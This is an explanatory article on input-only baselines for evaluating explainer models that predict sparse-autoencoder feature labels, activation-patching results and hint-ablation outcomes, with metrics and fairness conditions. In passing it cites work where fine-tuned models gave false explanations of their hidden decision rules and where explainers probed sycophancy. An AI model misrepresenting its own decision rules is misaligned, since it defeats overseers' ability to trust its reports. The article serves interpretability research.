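# Input-only baselines for explainers that predict feature activations or intervention outcomes

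## What trained explainers are asked to predict

An explainer is a language model trained to answer questions about the internal computation of a target model, which may be another language model or the model the explainer was trained from. In a typical question, the target model reads "Paris is the capital of" and continues with "France". Researchers then run it on "Rome is the capital of", save some of the activations it computes at the word "Rome", and write them over the corresponding activations in the Paris run. The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes and, if so, to what.

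An explainer can get this right in two ways. It can use the saved numbers, which carry information about Rome, to infer that the answer probably becomes "Italy". It can also guess from the text, because even someone who has never looked inside the model can suppose that tampering at the city's name matters more than tampering at "the", and that a changed answer will be some other country. Both methods produce the same sentence, so a test that counts correct sentences scores them equally.

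Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related method, in which one copy of a model turns activations into English and another copy reconstructs the activations from the English. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, partly to look for things the transcripts did not show. An auditor can already read the transcript, so an explanation that only restates what the transcript makes likely adds nothing to the audit, however accurate it is.

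### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama, Meta's family of open models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

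An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. A token's activations across successive layers make up its residual stream, the model's running state for that token. Inside each layer, a component called attention lets a token's state draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

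Because of this layout, a predictor that knows only the token and the layer will get some patching questions right. In "Paris is the capital of", the model predicts the next word from the state at "of", so whatever it has computed about Paris has to get there through attention in some layer. If researchers overwrite the state at "Paris" after the last layer, no later step uses it and the answer cannot change. Overwriting it in an early layer changes almost everything the model later computes about the city.

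### Features and their descriptions

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction in activation space. Such a direction is called a feature, and it is active on some tokens but inactive on most.

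To find the directions, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes an activation x and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary:

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one feature, and each number in c gives the strength of one feature on the token at hand (ReLU sets negative values to zero). Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by α, penalises activity, so that the network learns to describe each activation with few features. This does not establish that the directions it finds are the units in which the model computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls them "candidate" feature directions, and its case for having more of them than dimensions depends on superposition being real.

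A dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 131,000 features for each layer, far too many for people to label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use a second language model to write the labels. They run the target model over 10 million tokens of ordinary text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show the labelling model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and ask what the snippets have in common. One feature is active in "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal.

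The usual check on a label is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model receives the label and some new text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The simulator score is the correlation between predicted and true activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the label does not help. Scores vary widely. Among the first five features in one dictionary that Cunningham and colleagues trained, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms and court cases 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. An explainer trained on labels like these learns to reproduce the vague ones too.

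A feature description of this kind specifies which inputs activate the feature, but not what the feature then does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that pushes the model towards words connected with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

### Changing activations and changing prompts

Activation patching measures the causal effect of a model's activations on its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on the first and save its activations. They then run it on the second, replace a chosen activation with the saved one, and record how this changes the output. They usually repeat this across many layers and tokens.

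The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. If the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it handles the language. If the output changes, the patched activation was enough to cause the change in that context. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be elsewhere in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little until another component is disrupted and then take over part of its work. This redundancy differs between models and can't be determined from the prompt's text, which gives some reason to expect that text and general knowledge won't be enough to predict some results.

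Input ablation is simpler and needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers remove part of the prompt, run the model again and compare the answers. (In this field, "ablation" on its own often means setting activations to zero.) A standard case is a multiple-choice question ending with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer.

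*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to longer material and calls the removable part a cue. In one task, the cue is an instruction that frames a story of personal conflict in the first or third person, and the answer is the model's verdict on whether the narrator behaved badly. In another, the cue gives the user a role, and the answer is whether the model complies with or refuses a request.

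### Training on the outcomes

All these procedures cost computation, and patching also takes some expertise. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which they first posted in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, train language models to give the outcome directly. Their framework is general. Let M be the target model and q a question about it. An interpretability procedure T, which runs outside the explainer, takes M and q and returns an answer T(M, q). For a patching question, T is the patching experiment itself, with its result put into a sentence. The explainer receives q and learns to output that sentence. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

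L = −𝔼_q [ log p(T(M, q) | q) ]

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the procedure's answer, and 𝔼_q is the average over the training questions. The loss is low when the explainer puts high probability on the right sentence. How it gets there does not enter into the formula. If the text in q is enough to predict most of T's answers, training can lower the loss a long way by exploiting that regularity, with the vector barely used.

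The target model stays fixed while the explainer is trained. Li and colleagues start some explainers from the target model and others from different models. They do this to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained on the same task. An explainer that starts as the target is a slightly altered copy of it by the end of training, so the term "self-explanation" is only loosely accurate.

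They apply the framework to three tasks, and what the explainer gets to see is different in each.

For feature descriptions, the explainer gets a vector and its layer number, but no text from the target model. The prompt is a short English question, such as what the vector means at layer 12, with the vector inserted in place of a word's embedding. If the explainer uses vectors of a different length from the target's, a linear map trained along with the explainer converts between them. T is defined as searching for the description with the highest simulator score, but the training labels for Llama-3.1-8B come from Neuronpedia, a public database of features with automatically generated descriptions. Without the vector, a predictor could use only the layer number and its knowledge of which descriptions are common.

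For activation patching, the explainer gets a text, a location and a vector. The texts come from CounterFact, a collection of factual sentences like the one about Paris. The location is a token and a block of layers, because Li and colleagues patch several layers at once. They divide the target's layers into four blocks, average the Rome activations over one block, and write that average into every layer of the same block in the Paris run, so one vector represents the whole patch. The explainer has to predict whether the patch would change the most likely output, and what that output would be after the patch.

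The explainer never sees the sentence about Rome, so anything specific to Rome has to come from the vector. But every prompt ends with a list of permitted answers, which in the published example are France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown", and the list includes both the original and the patched-in country. The location also helps, because of the layout described above. Without correction, most patches would leave the answer unchanged, while patches at certain combinations of token and layer would always change it, and an explainer could do well by learning just that. Li and colleagues therefore sampled roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases and kept any single combination from dominating. This removes the crudest shortcut, but the sentence the explainer does see, the list of answers and the location all remain in the prompt.

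For input ablation, the explainer sees only text. It gets a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with a hint that names one of the four letters at random. It has to predict whether the target's answer would change if the hint were removed, and what the answer would then be. The prompt does not include the target's answer with the hint, so the explainer has to work out the answers with and without it. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the hint simply gives an answer, while for Llama it gives the answer to a "previous, unrelated question", a wording chosen so that changed and unchanged answers both occur often enough.

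Here the explainer receives no vector that a baseline could withhold, so privileged access takes another form. An explainer initialized from the target model processes the question with nearly the same weights as the target, so it computes much the same activations as it answers, while a different model computes different ones. Any advantage from privileged access has to come from this similarity, and a different model can compete only by learning how the target tends to behave.

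*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as whether a film review is positive. The model receives the layer number, the question and one or more activations, but not the review itself. The explainer in the feature task also receives no text, but a feature is a fixed direction in the dictionary, while an activation comes from processing a particular text and may contain much of the information in that text. The explainer may therefore still rely on the review's words even though they are not in the prompt.

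An explainer's score on any of these tasks therefore combines what it learns from the target's internal computation with what could be guessed from the text, the location and the most common answers. We can't tell from the score how much of the accuracy could come from the text alone.

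## What counts as an input-only baseline

An input-only baseline answers the same questions as the explainer and is scored against the same labels, but it receives none of the target model's activations. It measures how well the text alone predicts the answers. Let M be the target model, q the question, x the target's input text, y its output text and h the activations given to the explainer. The explainer predicts T(M, q), the result of the interpretability procedure, from q, h and whatever text its prompt includes. The baseline predicts it from q, x and y. The baseline can be a one-line rule or a fine-tuned language model as large as the explainer.

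The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates behavioural interpretability, which studies a model through input-output pairs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines its activations and parameters. An input-only baseline applies a behavioural method to a question about the model's mechanism.

It isn't always obvious which text belongs in x. In the patching task, the vector comes from "Rome is the capital of", a sentence missing from the explainer's prompt. A baseline that reads only the Paris sentence therefore lacks both the vector and the Rome sentence, and the explainer could beat it just because the vector reveals the word "Rome". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a control model trained without activations but given everything in the context window up to the point where the activations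 were taken, which is all the text those activations could draw on. By that standard, a strict baseline for patching would also read the Rome sentence.

### Forerunners

The idea comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018, two groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. If the hypothesis gave no clue to the label, these classifiers would do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI, a dataset of some 550,000 sentence pairs. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67% with a simple classifier that looks at words and word pairs. It did this well because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used negation in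 contradictions and general words such as "animal" or "outdoors" in entailments.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues also tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On a dataset derived from judgements about semantic roles, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which could read both sentences, scored 80.6%. On a dataset about resolving pronouns, it did no better than guessing the most common label. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

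Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, can have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and found that the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same. An edge detector, which is in effect an input-only baseline because it processes the image without any classifier, produced strikingly similar maps. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change with the weights, so the test can distinguish between methods.

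The name itself appears in Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They study sentences in which a model explains its own answers, and ask whether such a sentence helps an observer (here, a second language model) to predict the answer. The observer might succeed from the task input alone, so for each item they compute

1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

where ŷ is the model's answer, x the input and e the explanation, and each term is 1 if the observer predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. The second term is their input-only baseline. They also deal with explanations that simply give away the answer, as human-written ones did about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They average the difference separately over items where the observer can and can't get the answer from the explanation alone, then take the mean of the two averages, so that the larger group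 doesn't dominate.

### What the baseline receives

Baselines can receive more or less, and each addition tests another ordinary reason for a high score.

| The baseline receives | Example | If the explainer scores higher, its score does not come only from |
|---|---|---|
| The construction of the item | A rule that predicts "changed" for certain tokens and layers | The way researchers built the test |
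| The wording of the question | The most common answer among those the prompt permits | Frequent answers and suggestive phrasing |
| The target's input text | An untrained language model that reads the prompt | General knowledge applied to the prompt |
| Input and output text | The same model, also shown the target's answer | Whatever that model infers from visible behaviour |
| Input and output text, with training on the explainer's labels | A different language model fine-tuned on the recorded outcomes | Regularities in the target's behaviour that training can pick up |
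| The same, starting from the target's own weights | The explainer retrained without the activation | What those weights can recompute from the text |

The top row includes rules that use neither the explanation nor the text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) calls these explanation-free rules.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used a baseline from the third row. (They are not the Li and colleagues who trained the explainers described earlier.) They took the language model that a rival method used to decode activations and, without further training, gave it the question and the target's input text instead of the activations. On six sets of factual questions about Llama, this baseline and the better of two activation-reading methods both had an average accuracy of 0.64.

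Including the target's output can make a baseline much stronger. Suppose the prompt contains "Hint: The answer is B" and the target answers C. The target didn't follow the hint, so removing it will probably change nothing. In the hint task, the explainer isn't given the target's answer, and neither is a baseline that reads only the prompt. A baseline that is given the target's answer is therefore harder to beat than one with the same text as the explainer, and researchers should report which they used.

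Training on the labels matters because the outcomes of interpretability procedures follow patterns that are hard to guess. A language model that has never seen a patching result has little basis for estimating how often a patch in the last quarter of the layers changes the answer. Training it on a few thousand labelled examples, without any activations, will give it a good estimate.

The bottom row is the no-activation explainer. Li and colleagues built one for the patching task by removing the vector from the prompt, keeping the text, token and layer, and training again on the same outcomes. This baseline is the closest match to the explainer, since only the vector differs. It is also the least purely textual baseline in the table, because the target's weights recompute many of the target's activations, as in the hint task. Bauer and colleagues gave this as the reason their own version might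 work. In an early run, their version performed about as well as the model that received activations, but they were too unsure of the run to present it as strong evidence.

There is some evidence that models can use such recomputed activations. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict, from text alone, how its answer would change without a hint. They then patched activations at many layers and tokens, and measured the effect on both the model's answer and its prediction. The two effects correlated at 0.89, so the prediction depended on much the same activations as the answer. In a version trained without a penalty for changing its behaviour, the correlation was 0.53. A no-activation explainer that scores well may be doing something similar. To find out how much can be predicted from text without the target's weights, researchers also need the baseline in the fifth row, which trains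 a different model on the same labels.

### Controls that test something else

Four other comparisons common in papers on explainers are easy to mistake for input-only baselines, but in each the predictor usually still receives an activation.

A nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training vector that has the largest inner product with the new vector and copies its description. Li and colleagues use it to estimate how well an explainer could do by memorising training examples and interpolating between them. This is a useful check on generalisation, but the baseline uses only activations, so its score doesn't measure how well a method could do from the input text alone.

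The untrained explainer is the original language model, prompted with the same question and vector. Comparing a trained explainer with it shows how much the training helped, but the trained explainer can win by a wide margin without using the vector, because training also teaches the answer format and how often each outcome occurs. In the patching task, untrained models mostly guessed at random whether the output would change.

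For shuffled activations, researchers give a trained explainer a vector that belongs to another item. If accuracy falls, the explainer was using the vector, but the size of the fall can overstate how much the vector adds to the text. Suppose the vector and the text both point to "Italy". The explainer may learn to rely on the vector because it is the easier cue. When given a vector that points to "Spain", it then outputs "Spain", and accuracy collapses, although a model trained without vectors would have got "Italy" from the text. Retraining the explainer without vectors avoids this problem. Hase and colleagues instead trained their observer with either the input or the explanation withheld at random, so that it had practice with each missing. The same could be done with activations.

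The remaining control is the cross-model explainer, which starts from a different model but receives the target's activation. It tests the privileged access hypothesis, in which Li and colleagues use "privileged" to mean the advantage that a model has in explaining itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues instead call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its answers. An input-only baseline tests for privilege in this second sense.

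If an explainer built from the target model beats one built from another model, access to the vector can't explain the difference, because both received it. The better explainer may have decoded the vector better, or it may have ignored the vector and predicted the target's behaviour from the text, which is easier for a near-copy of the target. If the two explainers tie, both may still be decoding the vector well. Comparing explainers built from different models therefore can't establish whether either one reads activations.

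The linear map that passes the vector to the second model can also limit its explanations. When Li and colleagues trained that map beforehand to align the two models' activations, Llama-3.1-70B became much better at explaining Llama-3.1-8B, so part of a model's advantage in explaining its own activations comes from their format. The second model may also describe itself instead of the target. Guo and colleagues found that models trained on explanations of an earlier checkpoint, and frequently even of a similar model from another family, came to describe their own current behaviour more accurately than the behaviour in the labels. This happened when their behaviour stayed close enough to the labels during training, and it reversed when nothing limited the drift. A cross-model explainer with this tendency would make errors about the target that are unrelated to its ability to read the vector.

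Separating the effect of seeing the activation from the effect of starting from the target's weights takes four explainers. Two start from the target's weights and two from another model's, and in each pair one is trained with the activation and one without it. Comparing explainers within a pair measures how much the activation helps, and comparing across pairs measures how much the target's weights help.

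### The gap and the share

The gap is the explainer's score minus the best score that any baseline reaches from text:

gap = S(text and activation) − max S(text)

The explainer should have the text as well. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the reason for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Suppose an activation records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. A probe on this activation alone would do worse than a probe on the word itself, since most words aren't ambiguous. Subtracting the word probe's score from the activation probe's score would then give a negative number, even though the activation contains exactly the information the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline (here, the word) and the activation together, and another on the baseline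 with zeros in place of the activation, then subtract the second score from the first.

In ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, the plain difference measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Their method measured 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between layers disappeared. The same problem arises for an explainer that receives an activation but no text, because it can score below a text-only baseline and still have information that the baseline lacks.

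An activation is a fixed function of the text and the target's weights, so someone with both and unlimited computing power could work out every activation, and the gap would always be zero. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, meaning what a given family of predictors can extract. For example, an encrypted document has the same information about its topic as the original in the strict sense, but is much less useful to a reader without the key. An activation can help a predictor as decryption helps that reader, because the target has already done the computation. The size of the gap thus depends on which predictors researchers allow, and a gap against a small text classifier is little evidence of a gap against a large one.

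Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, derive a limit on how large the gap can be. An evaluator has a record D of the model's answers to some queries, a verbal explanation V from the model and a new input X, and must predict the model's output Y, which is yes or no. If the evaluator also gets W, the output of an interpretability tool, the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

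where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If W adds nothing, accuracy can't rise at all. If it adds 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the limit is 10 percentage points.

The share expresses the baseline's score as a fraction of what the explainer achieves above a floor:

share = (S(text) − floor) / (S(explainer) − floor)

The floor is the score a predictor gets with almost no information, for example by always giving the most common answer. The choice of floor matters a great deal. The invented numbers below illustrate this for an explainer that scores 80% and a baseline that scores 70% on a yes-or-no question.

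| Floor | Value | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 points | 88% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 10 points | 67% |
| Most common answer | 60% | 10 points | 50% |
| Best rule based on token and layer | 65% | 10 points | 33% |

All four rows could describe the same experiment. Someone can make the baseline look strong by leaving out the floor, or weak by choosing the highest floor available. The share also becomes unstable when the explainer barely beats the floor. The gap doesn't depend on the floor, but a 10-point gap means more when the explainer is only 15 points above the floor than when it is 50 above. It seems best to report the explainer, baseline and floor scores so that readers can calculate the share themselves.

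The formula gives a fairly high share for natural language inference. The best of three systems that Gururangan and colleagues retrained on SNLI scored 86.5%, against 67.0% for the hypothesis-only classifier and 34.3% for the most common label, so the gap is 19.5 points and the share is 63%. The system also correctly classified 72.7% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier missed, so it was clearly using the premise too. The share measures how much of the system's improvement over the most common label the hypothesis alone could account for, which may be more than the system actually got from the hypothesis alone. On the semantic-role dataset of Poliak and colleagues, the share is about 139%, because the baseline beat the full system.

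### Conditions of a fair comparison

The baseline has to learn from the same labels as the explainer. A text model that gives the correct answer to an exam question will mispredict the target whenever the target answers incorrectly, while one trained on the target's recorded outcomes can learn its mistakes. The baseline should also have the same number of examples and as much tuning as the explainer. Otherwise the performance gap between them includes the effect of training, which the untrained explainer is meant to measure.

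The baseline should also match the explainer in capacity, although a weak baseline that does well is informative. The simple classifier of Gururangan and colleagues came within two points of the neural network that Poliak and colleagues trained on SNLI hypotheses, so most of the traces there were easy to find. When a weak baseline does badly, a stronger one might still succeed, which is why the formula uses the best text score. Researchers should choose the best baseline on separate items, because if they try twenty and keep whichever does best on the test set, its score will be partly luck.

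The benchmark of Zhong and colleagues is an example of matching. They fine-tuned 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules over ten input fields, and every method had to predict a model's decisions after seeing the same ten labelled examples. In each method, one language model inferred the rule and another applied it, using the same prompts. The methods differed only in the additional information they provided, such as the output of an interpretability tool. Zhong and colleagues worried that a tool might otherwise seem to help only because its users had questioned the model more effectively. When the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, asking them worked as well as any tool. The best tools added 3 to 5 percentage points when the models gave no explanation or a false one.

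The explainer can also be at a disadvantage. In one test by Bauer and colleagues, a model had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation. Giving it activations from the last 50 tokens raised its score to 2.10 and moved it ahead of a baseline that read the full text. On a yes-or-no task about sycophancy, a model that reads activations was right half the time, which is chance, because it nearly always answered no. Accuracy alone would have hidden that its relative confidence in "yes" and "no" still separated the two classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

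Class balance needs checking within each kind of item as well as overall. Li and colleagues balanced their patching data, but their published counts for Llama are still uneven in places. When they patched the original answer in the list of options in layers 8 to 15, the output changed in 1,266 of 1,318 training cases, so a rule that uses only the location would be right 96% of the time there. Deleting the easy items can introduce new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead.

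Finally, the explainer and the baseline should answer the same items, and the statistical test should be paired. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the items where one method is right and the other wrong. As a hypothetical example, an explainer might lead the baseline by 20 items on a 200-item test, or 10 percentage points. If the explainer alone is right on 30 items and the baseline alone on 10, the test statistic is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, and a lead this large would arise by chance about once in 600 trials. If the counts are 60 and 40, the lead is the same but the statistic is only 4, which would arise by chance about once in 22 trials. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also use a stricter threshold because they test several tasks at once, and under such a correction the second result would not be significant.

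## Feature descriptions from a vector alone

In the feature task, a baseline has no text from the target model to use, only the layer number and knowledge of what the labels are usually like. Some labels recur. In a dictionary of 45,418 features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found 51 features labeled "The assistant should complete a code snippet". A predictor that always gave this label would exactly match about one feature in 900. It could score higher with a judge that gives partial credit, because a vague phrase is somewhat related to many labels.

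### Stand-ins for the missing text

The simplest stand-in for an input-only baseline gives every feature the same description, chosen to score as high as possible on the training features. A slightly better one chooses a description for each layer. The strongest is a no-activation explainer, which can learn the labels' usual subjects and wording. Li and colleagues used none of these for this task. Their two baselines, the nearest training feature and an untrained model, both receive the vector.

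Pepper and colleagues give some idea of what a no-activation explainer would write. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which converts a vector h into

f(h) = αh + b

before the model processes it. The number α and the vector b are the same for every feature. If h is zero, only b is left, and the model has no information about any particular feature. With an adapter trained on Neuronpedia's labels for Llama-3.1-8B, the model then wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With one trained on the 45,418-feature dictionary, it wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives".

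An adapter that only rescales the vector had a loss of 4.54 on held-out labels. Adding b reduced the loss to 1.79, which is about 85% of the improvement that the best adapter achieved. The adapter with b still uses the vector, so the 85% doesn't measure how much accuracy is available without it. The loss also counts every token of the label, so learning the usual wording lowers it a lot.

Another of their experiments shows that b mostly supplies the style of a label, while the vector h supplies most of its subject. They trained an adapter on labels in capital letters and varied the strength of h relative to b. To check the descriptions, they had the model write short texts matching each one and counted how often the feature was active on them. When h was weak, every description was in capitals, but only 13% of the texts activated the feature. When h was about four times stronger, 80% of the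 descriptions were in capitals and 43% of the texts activated the feature.

### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues trained their explainers on features of Llama-3.1-8B and held out 1,550 for testing, 50 from each of 31 layers. A GPT-4.1-mini judge rated how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They also gave the descriptions a simulator score, which doesn't involve the label.

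They also tested two kinds of vector that the explainers had not seen in training: full activations from ordinary web text, and differences between the activations on two factual prompts, as with the Paris and Rome sentences. Neither kind has a label, so only the simulator score applies. The table gives all scores multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Judge, features | Simulator, features | Simulator, full activations | Simulator, differences |
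|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
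| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

SelfIE, the untrained baseline, inserts the vector into Llama-3.1-8B in place of a word and prompts the model for the word's meaning. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) found that the answer depends heavily on the length of the inserted vector. If the vector is too short, the answers contradict each other, and if it is too long, they become generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". Li and colleagues tried five lengths and kept the best answer, so the scores in the table are an upper bound for this method.

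The nearest-training-feature baseline beats the SelfIE baseline by 18 points with the judge but scores about 3 points lower on the simulator score. One likely reason is that the nearest-neighbour method copies real Neuronpedia labels, while SelfIE's descriptions are closer to dictionary definitions. The judge's scores may therefore partly reward similarity to the labels in style or level of detail, which a no-activation explainer could also learn to produce.

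Several results suggest that the trained explainers use the vector. Training the linear map into Llama-3.1-70B beforehand raised its judge score from 63.9 to 74.1. Both versions trained on the same labels and received the same layer numbers, so knowledge of common labels can't explain the 10-point difference.

The data-efficiency curves give a rough estimate of the missing floor, the score of a no-activation explainer. With 1,024 training features per layer, less than 1% of the total, the Llama-3.1-8B explainer scored about 54 points with the judge (71% of its final score) and the Qwen3-8B explainer about 25 (35%). The nearest-neighbour method scored about 32. The Qwen explainer had trained on more than 30,000 labels by that point, probably enough to learn their usual subjects and wording. A no-activation explainer can't learn much else, so I would not be surprised if it scored around 25.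 In that case, about 50 of the Llama explainer's 76 points would come from the vector.

This estimate may be too low, because a model that misreads the vector can make specific wrong guesses where a vague phrase would have earned partial credit.

The layer number seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues removed it from 100 test prompts, 77% of the descriptions' first ten tokens stayed the same. With a false layer number, 75% did. This test measures change rather than accuracy, but Pepper and colleagues found something similar when they scored accuracy. With a single adapter for all 32 layers and no layer number, 65.7% of generated texts activated the feature, compared with 64.7% for 32 separate adapters. A baseline that uses only the layer could still beat a constant description, since an explainer that ignores the layer number may still be able to infer the layer from the vector.

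The evidence for privileged access is mixed, despite the 6-point lead over Qwen. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored as well as the target with the judge, so the advantage comes from having activations similar to the target's rather than from being the target. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, the target scored 43.5 with the judge, but its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the nearest-neighbour method at 32.4, and SelfIE scored 24.1.

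Similarity matters most for vectors outside the training set. On full activations, Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, well below both SelfIE and the nearest training feature, although it beat both on features. Its linear map was trained only on dictionary features and may not work on other vectors. The 70B model improved from 12.6 to 33.8 with a pre-trained map, which supports this explanation.

### Limits set by the labels

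Even an explainer that uses the vector well is trained only to match a label, which the labelling model wrote from text snippets alone. A perfect explainer could therefore beat every no-activation baseline by a wide margin and still describe only a pattern in the inputs.

The labels are also noisy. Neuronpedia's own labels had a simulator score of 43.3, slightly below the 45.1 of the explainer trained on them. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed about 27% to genuine explainer errors, 43.5% to poor labels and 11% to mistakes by the judge. The remaining 18% involved features that are active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, which leaves few examples to learn from. Li and colleagues count these as more excusable explainer errors, which brings the explainer's share to about 45%.

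In one case, a feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. This analysis covers only descriptions that scored zero, so it can't measure how often explainers get full marks for reproducing a wrong label.

Pepper and colleagues also found that their adapter's descriptions can be better than the labels it was trained on. On Llama-3.3-70B, texts written from the descriptions activated the feature 71% of the time, compared with 63% for texts written from the training labels and their paraphrases, counting the best of six attempts for each. They compare this to regression, where a line fitted through many noisy points can be more accurate than the points themselves. The result is further evidence that the vector contributes information, because a predictor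 that used only the distribution of labels could not correct the label of a particular feature.

### Labels for networks with random weights

An accurate label need not reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for three kinds of random network:

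- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input

A control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the model could no longer recognise words.

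Llama-3.1-70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in new text. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the ROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random networks did relatively worse at small sizes. Earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

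The input probably explains this. A random network still starts from the same embedding each time a token appears, so a feature can be active on one word even if the network has learned nothing about it. One feature in a random network was active on "small", and its label described adjectives of size. Another was active on "tasks", and its label described jobs and responsibilities.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens:

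H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in its strongest examples. Entropy is zero if the feature is active on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay low. The trained models also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, only that average label scores don't show whether they have.

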